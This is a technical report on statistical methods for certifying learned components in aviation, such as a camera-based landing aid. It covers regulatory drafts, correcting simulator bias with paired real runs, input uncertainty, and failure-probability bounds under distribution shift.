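Aviation regulators want statistical evidence for learned components, but the main documents are still drafts. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a first proposal for detailed specifications in November 2025 and presents it as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the agency was still moving towards such requirements in September 2026.

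The more technical guidance is in EASA's concept papers. One objective, LM-04, calls for quantifiable generalization bounds, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) observes that EASA does not specify the tools and processes. Developers therefore largely decide for themselves how to obtain the bounds. A new draft of the concept paper, on which EASA (2026) took comments until August, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a person present. In a discussion paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions and how it connects to the safety assessment. Pai's derivation is an attempt to make that connection,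 which he found missing from the guidance available when he wrote.

Industry's main contribution is a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Working group WG-114 at the European standards body EUROCAE and committee G-34 at the American body SAE are writing it. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (August 2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December, with worked use cases to follow in June 2027.

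The first edition will cover only assurance levels C and D, which are less critical than A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there is no agreement yet on the two higher levels, and that EASA will not accept learned components there for now. The hypothetical runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues examined is at level A, so it would be out of scope.

The FAA objects that the draft standard focuses too much on the development process and not enough on evidence about the finished model. It expects applicants to set requirements for the deployed model's expected error and for the statistical confidence in its output, and then to show that the model meets them. So far it has agreed on a means of compliance for a level D advisory tool from Collins Aerospace, in which a small neural network recommends cruising altitudes. That network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which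 could supply the correct answer for as many test inputs as the developer wants, but there is no such reference for a runway camera.

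## Correcting for errors in the simulator

The calculations so far assume that the simulated landing aid behaves like the real one. Measuring the simulator's error requires real runs.

### What went wrong on the test flights

Balduzzi and colleagues tested a prototype on two flights with a total of eighteen approaches (their appendix plots twenty) and compared its output with GPS. On two approaches of the first flight, the pilot deliberately left the course with fast turns, and the system lost the runway for a few seconds. The onboard computer was too slow to run the runway detector more than once every 1.4 seconds, or about every eight camera images. Between detections, the software calculated the runway's position in the image from the image's rotation, which can fail in a fast turn. On the second flight, the guidance was slightly inaccurate because the database had the wrong runway width.

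A simulation that samples the network's errors would have shown neither problem, because it has no detector that could lose the runway and no computer that could fall behind. It produces six numbers for every frame, so the filter always has a measurement.

The width error disappears in simulation for a different reason. The simulator's formula A⁻¹ and the converter's formula A both use the runway's width. Suppose the runway is 30 metres wide but the database lists it as 27. If the simulator uses 27 in both formulas, the error cancels out and the computed altitude is exactly right. On a real approach, the camera photographs a 30-metre runway while the converter uses 27, so the computed altitude is 10% too low.

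A developer can easily add these problems to the simulator, by using separate true and database widths and by withholding measurements during fast turns, but only after thinking of them. Balduzzi and colleagues separately calculated how often the tracker would lose a runway, but assumed that the detector processes six frames a second.

The flights also exposed more serious faults. With two parallel runways in view, the system twice failed to settle on the right one and gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges that looked like a runway. In their appendix, Balduzzi and colleagues report two approaches on which the system tracked something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. The prototype had no working check for unfamiliar images, but they say the later version easily recognizes this situation. They class undetected wrong guidance as a major failure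 when a pilot is flying and as catastrophic on an autonomous aircraft. All these faults arise in the detector and tracker, before the stage where the error simulation begins.

### What each kind of simulation leaves out

A developer can sample errors, render synthetic images for the real networks to process, or replay images recorded in flight. The table compares these three methods for the landing aid.

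| | Sampling errors | Rendering images | Replaying recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that run | Pose converter, filter | Networks, tracker, pose converter, filter | Networks, tracker, pose converter, filter |
| Available approaches | Any path | Any path in the modelled scenes | Only those already flown |
| Failures it cannot produce | False detections, lost runways, any error missing from the error model | Failures due to image effects that the renderer lacks | Failures on other paths or in unrecorded conditions |
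| Shows the runway lost in fast turns? | No | Only if the detector runs as slowly as in flight | Only if the detector runs as slowly as in flight |
| Shows the wrong runway width? | Only with separate true and database widths | Only if the scene's width does not come from the same database | Yes, if GPS or another reference gives the true position |

Rendering tests the most software on new approaches, but the images may be too easy. Daedalean's renderer builds three-dimensional scenes from flight surveys, or from aerial photographs and terrain data, and can add lens defects and sensor noise. The company used it to create 30,000 runway images with exact labels. The network's median error in the left-right angle was 0.1 degrees on synthetic images, compared with 0.4 on real ones and 1.7 on new runways, and the bias found on new runways did not appear on the synthetic images. The comparison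 somewhat favors the synthetic images because the training set included some of them. Still, a developer who tested only on rendered approaches would have missed the bias.

Some components may not work on rendered images at all. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a simulated braking test that leaves out two components because they were trained on real images. One estimates how fast an object is approaching, and the other refines the estimate of its distance. The test therefore provides no evidence about either.

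Generative models, which produce video frames directly, are a newer way to render. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) uses such a model to generate the front camera's view while a driving program steers and other road users follow their recorded paths. To check the simulator, the researchers fed in the recorded human driving, which got through all 90 test events. This is good evidence that the simulator does not cause failures of its own, but it is little evidence about whether it reproduces the failures that real images would cause.

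Replay avoids the problem of realism because the images are real. Daedalean recorded the camera images and the messages between components partly so that engineers can run new software on old flights. But the aircraft's path is fixed. If new guidance would have led the pilot to fly differently, the recording doesn't have the images the camera would have captured.

### Error models in driving simulation

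Developers of self-driving cars also sample perception errors. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) notes that they can build an error model from engineering knowledge, real data or simulated data.

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, built a model of perception errors from 1,000 recorded street scenes, each 20 seconds long. They ran the scenes through the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and compared the objects it reported with the annotated ones. They then divided the car's surroundings into zones 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, and sorted the objects in each zone by how much of each object was visible. For each combination of zone and visibility, they fitted a normal distribution to the position errors and a Markov chain to the detections. The Markov chain makes the chance of detecting an object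 depend on whether the software detected it a moment earlier, so it can reproduce long runs of missed detections.

The team then replaced the perception software in a driving simulator with this error model. They compared three sensor setups in three scenarios, with 500 runs of each combination. The table shows how often the car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian or vehicle ahead, an event they consider as severe as a collision.

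| Sensors | Pedestrian steps into the road | Slower car ahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar (laser scanner) only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the pedestrian scenario, the camera-only setup detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two, so comparing detection rates would not have revealed its failure. It failed because its position estimates were so inaccurate that the driving software did not predict the collision.

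The percentages themselves deserve less trust, because they describe a hypothetical car that combines Apollo's software with the sensors of the vehicle that made the recordings. Piazzoni and colleagues say that an error model is valid only if the simulated car behaves as it would with the real perception system, and that checking this for a model fitted to real data requires physical tests. Comparing the error distributions is easier, but they consider it less effective.

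Their model also treats each object separately. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024), in *EMPERROR*, point out that such models miss duplicate detections and errors that affect a group of objects together. They trained a neural network to generate all the detections in a scene at once, including false ones. They then searched for the plausible errors that do the most harm, which raised the collision rate of a driving program by up to 85%. This figure can't be used as a failure probability because the search selected for harmful errors, but it shows that realistic errors can cause collisions that simpler error models might never produce.

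### Correcting the failure rate with paired runs

A better simulator still has an unknown error. To measure it, a tester can recreate each real run in the simulator, with the same runway, flight path, sun and weather, and compare the outcomes. Let rᵢ be 1 if the i-th real run fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let sᵢ be the same for its simulated twin. The tester makes n such pairs and N additional simulated runs with outcomes s′ⱼ. The corrected estimate is

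f̂ = (1/N) · Σ s′ⱼ + (1/n) · Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ),

which is the simulated failure rate plus the average difference between real and simulated outcomes. However biased the simulator is, the estimate is correct on average, because the bias in the first term cancels against the bias in the second. This requires the pairs and the additional runs to be random draws from the same input distribution.

Suppose that the simulated landing aid fails in 2% of 10,000 runs. In 200 pairs, the real system fails 7 times. The simulator fails in 4 of those 7 pairs and in no others. The outcomes therefore differ in three pairs, the average difference is 3/200 = 1.5%, and the corrected estimate is 3.5%. Its standard error is

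√(Var(s)/N + Var(r − s)/n) = √(0.0196/10,000 + 0.0148/200) ≈ 0.9 percentage points.

The 200 real runs alone also give 3.5%, but with a standard error of 1.3 points. Matching the precision of the paired result without a simulator would take about 450 real runs.

The two estimates agree only because the simulator's failure rate is 2% in both the pairs and the 10,000 runs. If the rate in the 10,000 runs had been 2.6%, the corrected estimate would be 4.1%. The correction would raise the estimate because the extra failures would suggest that the 200 real approaches were easier than average.

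The normal approximation puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 4.9% with 95% confidence, but it is rough because only three pairs differ. A safer limit uses the fact that the real failure rate can't exceed the simulated rate plus the share of approaches on which only the real system fails. The Clopper-Pearson upper limits are 2.35% for the simulated rate (at 99% confidence) and 4.0% for that share (at 96%), which add up to 6.3% at 95% confidence. The real runs alone give 6.5%, so the pairs make the best estimate considerably more precise but barely improve the guaranteed limit.

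### Control variates and prediction-powered inference

Statisticians know this kind of correction as a control variate, a cheap quantity that helps to estimate an expensive one. The general form has an adjustable weight λ:

f̂ = r̄ + λ · (s̄′ − s̄),

where r̄ and s̄ are the real and simulated averages over the pairs, and s̄′ is the average over the additional simulated runs. Setting λ to 1 gives the paired correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. With many simulated runs, the best value is the covariance of r and s divided by the variance of s. It reduces the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² times that of the real runs alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. In the example, ρ is 0.75 and the best λ is 0.98, so the simple correction is nearly optimal. A less accurate simulator would get a smaller weight.

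Prediction-powered inference applies the same idea to machine-learning predictions. Astronomers, for example, can classify a few galaxies by hand, let a neural network classify many more, and use the hand-labelled ones to correct the network's bias. In robot tests, the simulator takes the place of the network.

The methods differ mainly in their confidence intervals. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses an interval that is valid for any number of runs, provided the scores lie between known limits. The paper compares it with a recent control-variate method that estimates the variance from the same few pairs. On artificial data where the true value was known, the control-variate intervals were sometimes narrower but contained that value less often than their stated confidence level. The problem grew with more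 simulated runs, because the method then relied too heavily on the simulator.

### A test with a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tried their method on a robot arm that picks up an object and puts it on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They scored each attempt from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success). They tested two control programs, one trained only to move a tomato and the other a general-purpose robot model fine-tuned on seven objects.

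To make the pairs match, they gave the real and simulated robots the same random seed. They also averaged each simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions, since a tiny shift can change whether a grasp succeeds. The table gives averages over 100 random selections of 60 pairs. The general-purpose model appears twice, with and without a difficult starting position.

| Control program | Additional simulations | Correlation, real and simulated | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
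|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a tomato | 700 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose, with the difficult position | 2,100 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose, without it | 2,100 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato program, the 90% confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. The differences had about half the variance of the real scores, which by the normal approximation would reduce the number of real trials needed by nearly half. With the guaranteed interval, the reduction was only about a quarter.

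More simulation helps only up to a point. When the team drew as many as 50,000 simulated results by reusing objects, the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000. The remaining width came from uncertainty in the average difference, which only more pairs can reduce.

The guarantee assumes that the additional simulated objects follow the same distribution as the 120 real ones, but the additional objects came from a public collection. For the general-purpose model with the difficult position, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the others. The correction treats this gap as a sign that the paired objects were easier than average. If the collection instead contains harder objects than the robot will meet in use, the corrected score is too low.

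### When pairing gives no gain

Pairing helps only if the differences vary less than the real results. When failures are rare, this means that more than half of the simulator's failures must occur on runs where the real system also fails. In the landing example, all four do. If those four had occurred on approaches where the real system succeeded, 11 pairs would differ instead of three. The estimate would still be 3.5%, but its standard error would be 1.7 percentage points, higher than the 1.3 from the real runs alone.

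A simulator that samples errors at random is likely to break this rule. Even on the same flight path, its errors are unrelated to those the network made on the real images, so its failures coincide with real ones only where the path is difficult. Running many simulations for each real approach and using their average as sᵢ removes much of this noise, as it did for the robot arm.

Tuning the simulator can also bias the correction. If a developer adjusts the simulator until it reproduces the paired runs, the differences on those pairs understate the remaining error, and the developer needs new pairs to measure it.

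The simulator has little to predict when the system rarely fails. In the robot test without a gain, the average real score was 0.98. A landing aid fit for service should fail far less often, so even a few hundred pairs would probably contain no failures. The average difference and its calculated standard error would then both be zero, although the simulator might still be wrong. By the zero-failure rule, 200 pairs without a difference show only that real and simulated outcomes differ on less than 1.5% of approaches, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take 3 million pairs, which requires as many real approaches as testing the system directly.

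For the landing aid, pairing is therefore better suited to quantities the developer can measure on every flight, such as the average altitude error or how often the tracker briefly loses the runway. When there are too few real runs to check the failure rate of the whole pipeline, the developer has to bound the modelling error of each component instead.

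## Bounds for shifted or poorly known input distributions

Even a corrected simulation averages over an input distribution, and developers rarely know the right one. If they know only the operating limits, they can bound the failure probability only by its worst value within those limits. But they often also have a log of real operations, know how service differs from testing, or have reason to think the difference is small.

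### Coverage and frequency

Balduzzi and colleagues measure how well their data cover the operating space with a coverage ratio, the share of cells that contain at least one image. When each position parameter is divided into ten intervals, about 700 of the 1,000 cells contain an image. The empty cells would be hard to fill with more flight hours because they lie where flying is dangerous, such as close to the runway at a large sideways angle.

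Other gaps matter less or are easier to close. The data contain few images with the sun more than 70 degrees above the horizon, but the sun's effect on the camera hardly changes beyond that angle. Covering runways wider than 50 metres, desert surroundings and bad weather requires more flights. For the dangerous positions, the developers have to rely on altered or synthetic images and then account for how these differ from real ones.

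The ratio depends heavily on the choice of cells. Adding the sun's two angles and the runway's length and width, each split into ten intervals, would raise the number of cells to 10 million. Daedalean's roughly 200,000 real images could fill at most 2% of them.

A cell with one image also counts as much as a cell with 10,000, so data can cover every cell and still have the wrong frequencies. This is why Balduzzi and colleagues treat representativity (matching the operating distribution) as a stronger requirement than completeness. Their data are partly representative, since most images come from near the centreline and from common glide slopes of 3.5 to 4.5 degrees. But they do not estimate the operating distribution, and leave that to the analysis of a production system.

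### Input distributions estimated from a log

A developer could estimate the operating distribution from a log of real approaches and draw simulated approaches from the estimate. Barton, Lam and Song (2022), in *Input Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation*, note that a finite simulation has Monte Carlo error even when its input distributions are known. Estimating a distribution adds another error. Song, Nelson and Pegden (2014), in *Advanced Tutorial*, call the effect of this error input uncertainty and observe that it often goes unmeasured.

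The variances of the two errors add up. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Stochastic Simulation* (2019) writes this as

σ_T² = σ_I² + σ_S²,

where σ_T² is the total variance, σ_I² the part due to the inputs and σ_S² the part due to the simulation. More runs reduce σ_S², but only more real data reduce σ_I².

The hypothetical pipeline introduced at the start fails on one approach in a hundred at dusk and one in a million by day. An operator's log of 500 approaches contains 25 at dusk, so the developer simulates dusk 5% of the time and estimates a failure probability of about 5 in 10,000. The table gives the standard deviations of this estimate, in units of one in 10,000.

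| Logged approaches | Simulated runs | From the simulation | From the inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10,000 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1 million | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 100 million | 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50,000 | 1 million | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Going beyond a million runs barely improves the overall precision. A developer who made 100 million runs and reported only the simulation error would claim a precision of about 0.4%, when the log supports only about 20%. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (Xie, Nelson and Barton, 2020) recommends splitting the variance in this way so that the developer can see whether more simulation alone can help.

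In this example a formula gives the input variance. When the log describes many quantities at once, such as wind, light, runway and flight path, the usual tool is the bootstrap, which treats the log as a stand-in for the real world and measures how much the result changes when the log changes by chance:

1. From the m logged approaches, draw m at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
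2. Estimate the input distribution from this resample.
3. Make R simulation runs with that distribution and record the share that fail.
4. Repeat the first three steps B times.
5. Calculate the variance of the B shares. It contains simulation noise as well, so subtract the average variance within a resample, divided by R. The remainder estimates the input variance.

*Robust Output Analysis with Monte-Carlo Methodology* (2022) uses this kind of variance analysis and also corrects for the bias that arises when the output depends nonlinearly on the inputs.

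The subtraction works well only if the simulation noise is not much larger than the input effect. In the dusk example, the two are equal at about 53,000 runs per resample, or 53 million runs for 1,000 resamples. For a pipeline that fails once in a million approaches, with the same 20% input error, they are equal at about 26 million runs per resample. A longer log requires more runs, because it reduces the input variance and makes it harder to distinguish from the noise.

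*Subsampling to Enhance Efficiency in Input Uncertainty Quantification* (2018) therefore studies smaller resamples. Since the input variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, resamples a tenth as large have ten times the variance. The developer can then estimate it with a tenth as many runs and divide the result by ten. *Orthogonal Bootstrap* (2024) also uses semiparametric methods to reduce the number of runs. Xie and colleagues fit an equation that predicts the simulation's output from the parameters of its inputs, and run the bootstrap on the equation. Barton, Lam and Song say in *Revisiting Direct Bootstrap Resampling for Input Model Uncertainty* (2018) that such equations have disadvantages when there are many input distributions, or when the simulation draws directly from recorded data.

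No bootstrap that resamples the log can produce a situation that the log doesn't contain. If none of the 500 approaches took place over snow, no resample will include snow. By the zero-failure rule, snow could still make up to 0.6% of operations at 95% confidence. If it did make up 0.6% and the pipeline always failed over snow, the true failure probability would be more than ten times the estimate.

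### Reweighting for a known shift

Sometimes the developer knows how service will differ from testing. The test results can then be corrected with importance weights, the same device that corrects a rare-event simulation. Here the developer did not choose the test distribution to produce failures, so the weights may be much less favourable. Each test run gets the weight

w(x) = frequency of x in use / frequency of x in testing.

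If dusk makes up 0.1% of the tests and 5% of operations, a dusk run has a weight of 50 and a daytime run a weight of about 0.95.

Unequal weights make the data worth less. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For 20,000 test approaches with these weights, the effective sample size is about 5,900. This is a reasonable guide to the precision of an average to which all approaches contribute about equally, but it is misleading for rare failures. If none of the 20,000 approaches failed, applying the zero-failure rule to 5,900 runs would give a limit of 0.05%. But only 20 of the approaches were at dusk, and 20 clean runs allow a dusk failure rate of up to 14%, which would add up to 0.7 percentage points to the overall failure probability. A safe shortcut is to multiply the ordinary test bound by the largest weight, which gives 0.75%. This works because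 no situation is more than 50 times as common in use as in testing, so the failure probability cannot be more than 50 times as high.

Conformal prediction can use the same weights. The ordinary method ranks the calibration scores and counts them equally, while the weighted method adds up their weights from the lowest score upward. The threshold is the smallest score at which this sum reaches a fraction 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new image, whose score the method treats as infinite.

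In the earlier example with 19 calibration images and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the two largest scores were 1.7 and 2.6, and the threshold was 1.7. Suppose those two images were taken at dusk, and that dusk images should count three times as much as the other 17. For a new daytime image, the weights add up to 17 + 6 + 1 = 24. The running total is 20/24, or 83%, at a score of 1.7 and 23/24, or 96%, at 2.6, so the threshold rises to 2.6. For a new dusk image, the weights add up to 26, and even at the largest score the running total is only 23/26, or 88%, which is below the required 90%. Two dusk images are therefore too few to give a finite interval with the required guarantee.

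The method needs the correct weights, but *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) points out that these are hard to obtain for high-dimensional inputs. For example, nobody can write down how frequent a particular 128-by-128-pixel image is. A developer can instead calculate weights from a few recorded quantities, such as distance and sun angle, but this corrects only for changes in those quantities.

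If a situation occurs in use but never in testing, the test data have no support there. The weight would be infinite, and there is no run to apply it to. Examples are the landing aid's 300 empty cells and the runway that Balduzzi and colleagues left out of their error table. Without further assumptions, the developer has to count every approach in such situations as a failure. If one approach in a thousand falls in these situations, the bound cannot fall below 0.1%.

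### Worst cases for a shift of limited size

Usually nobody knows the new frequencies, but some shift is almost certain. Cauchois and colleagues cite a study that rebuilt the test sets of two standard image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures. Accuracy on the rebuilt sets was still 3–15% lower than published for one benchmark and more than 11% lower for the other. Cauchois and colleagues also calibrated 95% prediction intervals on nine data sets and then reweighted the test data along the direction in which the inputs varied most. Coverage often fell below 95% even for small changes.

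If the shift is unknown, we can assume a limit on its size and calculate the worst result within that limit. Let q be the failure probability under the test distribution and p the failure probability in use.

The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is also the smallest share of approaches that someone would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. Failure is an event, so its two probabilities differ by at most d, and

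p ≤ q + d.

Equality holds if the shift only replaces safe approaches with failing ones. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which is about when an optimization program may stop searching, proves the same rule for conformal guarantees. If coverage is 1 − α before a shift of size d, it is at least 1 − α − d afterward.

This rule cannot support claims about very rare failures unless d is also very small. With q at one in a million and d at 0.001, the bound on p is 0.001001, about a thousand times the original claim. More testing does not help, since even a pipeline that never failed under the test distribution would get a bound of 0.001. Keeping the bound at or below two in a million requires d to be at most one in a million. To rule out even a single specified new situation of that frequency, an operator would need a log of 3 million real approaches,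 as many as a direct test would require.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures a shift by the average logarithm of the weight w(x), taken over approaches in use. If D is its permitted value, Cauchois and colleagues show how to reduce the worst case to a problem with a single unknown. Recording only whether each approach failed throws information away, which can never increase the divergence. The two failure probabilities must therefore satisfy

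p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D,

and the largest p that does so is the bound. For q = 0.001 and D = 0.01, trying values of p gives:

| p | Left-hand side | Within the limit of 0.01? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.0050 | 0.0041 | Yes |
| 0.0080 | 0.0097 | Yes |
| 0.0082 | 0.0101 | Just over |
| 0.0100 | 0.0141 | No |

The bound is about 0.0082, eight times the tested failure probability. The worst shift makes all failing approaches eight times as common and all others slightly rarer. In practice, q is an upper limit from a test, so the bound holds at that test's confidence level.

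The divergence gives a tighter bound for rare failures than total variation does, because making a rare event many times more common greatly increases the divergence. The bound is still too loose to support the one-in-a-million claim. With D = 0.001 it is about 230 in a million, and keeping it below two in a million requires D to be less than 0.0000004.

These limits are also loose when most of the added approaches succeed. Raising the share of dusk approaches from 0.1% to 5% gives a total variation distance of 0.049 and a divergence of 0.148. With q at 1.1 in 100,000, the total variation bound allows a failure probability of up to 4.9% and the divergence bound allows up to 2.2%, while the actual value is 0.05%. The bounds must allow for all the additional approaches being of the most dangerous kind, but 99 in 100 dusk approaches succeed.

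Only a limit on the weights themselves gives a bound proportional to q. If no kind of approach is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, a rate of one in a million in testing becomes at most ten in a million in use. But assuming such a limit, or a finite divergence, rules out any situation that the test distribution doesn't include. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, regard this as a key weakness of earlier methods.

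### Small changes everywhere and large changes in a few cases

A slightly hazier lens changes every image a little. Total variation treats this as a complete replacement of the data, although the errors may hardly change. A Wasserstein distance instead measures how far values move. In the version used here, a shift has size at most ε if every test run can be paired with a deployment run so that their scores differ by at most ε.

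The tester can then correct for the shift by testing against a stricter limit. Suppose that the glide-slope error may not exceed 0.3 degrees and that haze can change a run's largest error by at most 0.05 degrees. The tester counts every run with an error above 0.25 degrees as a failure. If none of 3 million runs fails, the one-in-a-million claim holds in haze too. The stricter test is harder to pass. If a run's largest error were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.06 degrees, 0.6 runs in a million would exceed 0.3 degrees, but 31 in a million would exceed 0.25.

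Aolaritei and colleagues combine both kinds of change in a Lévy-Prokhorov ball. All runs may move by up to ε, and a share ρ of them may change arbitrarily. For a requirement that the score S stay at or below t,

p ≤ P(S > t − ε under the test distribution) + ρ.

Setting ε to zero gives the total variation rule, and setting ρ to zero gives the Wasserstein rule. The ball includes situations that never occurred in testing, but ρ, like d, adds directly to the bound, which is a drawback when failures are rare.

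Robust conformal prediction turns these bounds into wider intervals. For a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the (1 − α + ρ) quantile of the calibration scores, plus ε, apart from a small correction for the number of calibration images. With α at 10% and ρ at 5%, the developer uses the 95% quantile instead of the 90% one. Once ρ reaches α, the method gives no finite threshold. Cauchois and colleagues adjust the quantile for divergences in a similar way. With D = 0.01, the miss rate in testing must be at most 6.3% to keep the miss rate in use within 10%.

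In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared such corrections on recorded traffic. They predicted each vehicle's position six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and direction. They calibrated a circle around the prediction on 1,000 vehicles driving straight, with a target coverage of 90%, and tested it on turning vehicles. They repeated this with 1,000 random calibration sets.

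| Correction | Allowance | Average coverage | Calibration sets that reached 90% | Circle's radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.9% | 0% | 20.3 m |
| Wasserstein | 8 m | 91.8% | 96.6% | 31.1 m |
| Lévy-Prokhorov, guarantee on average | 5 m and 5% | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2 m |
| Lévy-Prokhorov, guarantee for the set drawn | 5 m and 5% | 96.9% | 100% | 36.7 m |

A guarantee that holds on average can thus leave a third of developers with too little coverage, and the stronger guarantee adds another 6 metres to the bound. The Wasserstein correction adds less here because it does not allow for arbitrary changes in the input distribution.

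A second comparison shows that how different two settings look can be a poor guide to how much the error will change. When Long and colleagues calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, the 90th-percentile error changed only from 23.9 to 23.7 metres, but between straight driving and turning it rose from 20.2 to 29.7 metres. Their predictor uses only the vehicles' motion, so differences in how the cities look on camera don't affect its input.

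It is difficult to work out how much a change in an image will change a network's error. Aolaritei and colleagues multiply the size of the image change by a Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the score can change with the input. Their estimate of this constant gave a rather loose bound, so they used 2 instead, which gave enough coverage in all their tests with artificial noise. That value is sensible for an experiment, but it guarantees nothing about a new kind of noise.

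### How large a shift to allow

The main objection to these bounds is that they all take the size of the shift as given. A developer who doesn't know what will change may not know how much it will change either. Long and colleagues concede that all the methods make assumptions. They say it is still an open problem to estimate the allowance for shift from data and account for the error in that estimate in the guarantee.

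In their test on artificially degraded photographs, they set the allowance so that one method just reached 90% average coverage at the mildest of five levels of degradation. The method with the stronger guarantee held up at the two mildest levels for noise, blur and fog, but deteriorated at higher levels, where the allowance was too small. Aolaritei and colleagues applied their method to wildlife photographs from new camera locations and found allowances that restored 90% coverage with about 7 candidate species out of 182. They could identify these allowances because they had labelled photographs from the new locations, but a developer with such labels could calibrate on them directly.

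The allowance can be estimated from past shifts. Cauchois and colleagues propose a method but describe it as "still heuristic". *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) tests a more ambitious version, in which a model predicts both the distribution and the size of the ball around it for each situation. The ball was meant to contain the true distribution 95% of the time, but in an experiment with shifted conditions it did so only 70% of the time, compared with 89% for a simple method that ignored the situation. In the worst of four test conditions, the rate was 19%. The failures were concentrated where the model had to extrapolate, which is where a developer most needs the allowance to be right. A small predicted ball did not indicate that the prediction was reliable.

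*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) offers a more convincing answer for shifts with an observable cause. It assumes that the distribution depends on something the system can observe during operation, such as traffic density or visibility. A generative model, trained on data from a range of conditions, produces artificial calibration data for the currently observed value. The allowance then only has to cover the difference between the generated and the real data, which should be much smaller than the whole shift. In the paper's simulations of a robot among moving obstacles, the method still needed this allowance when the generated data were close to the real data. A landing aid could use visibility and sun angle in the same way, but the generator could not account for a cause that nobody measured.

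A developer can sometimes calculate the size of the shift. For example, a vehicle's driving can change how pedestrians behave, and *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on this shift from how strongly pedestrians can react. Other distances, such as the maximum mean discrepancy, are easier to estimate from samples.

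A developer can also avoid guessing the size of the shift by calculating the largest shift under which the claim still holds. Suppose the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 approaches, and testing has shown a rate of at most one in 100,000. The requirement is still met if the total variation distance is at most 9 in 100,000, the divergence is at most 0.00014, or no kind of approach becomes more than ten times as common. The increase in dusk approaches from 0.1% to 5% exceeds all three limits.

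An operator can compare these tolerances with a log of real approaches. To show with 95% confidence that one specified new situation occurs in fewer than 9 of every 100,000 approaches, the operator needs about 33,000 logged approaches in which it never appears. That is slightly more than the 30,000 failure-free approaches that would demonstrate the requirement directly, but the log is much easier to collect because nobody has to record the aircraft's true position to measure the system's errors. The operator has to name the situation beforehand, so the log cannot rule out situations that nobody thought to look for.

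## Combining component evidence without testing the whole system

Distribution shift can also arise between the components of a pipeline. Separate teams usually test their components alone, on inputs they chose themselves, but in the finished system each component receives the previous one's output. The landing aid's runway extractor, for example, works on crops that depend on the detector and tracker. If its developers tested it only on crops they had centred by hand, it could do well in the test and much worse in flight, where the runway may lie near the edge of the crop.

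### What separate tests can establish

*agent-risk* (2026), which deals with changes to AI agents, gives three conditions under which tests of a component alone determine how it behaves in the assembled system. The tester must know how often each situation occurs in that system, the component must behave the same way in a given situation whether it runs alone or in the system, and the tests must include every situation that occurs. If the tests miss some situations, they narrow the component's failure probability only to an interval as wide as the total probability of those situations. Suppose the extractor fails on 0.1% of centred crops, and 2% of the crops in flight are off-centre in a way that nobody tested. Its failure probability in flight is then between 0.098% and 2.098%.

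The combined result also depends on whether failures coincide. If one component fails on 1% of approaches and another on 2%, at least one fails on 2% to 3% of approaches. This uncertainty matters more for redundant components. Two channels that each fail on 1% of approaches fail together on 0.01% if they are independent, but on up to 1% if they aren't. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) therefore takes the worst case over all joint distributions that fit the data, unless someone has run the whole system. A fitted model of the dependence can give a more precise figure, but it can be badly wrong in ways that tests of single components and pairs cannot detect.

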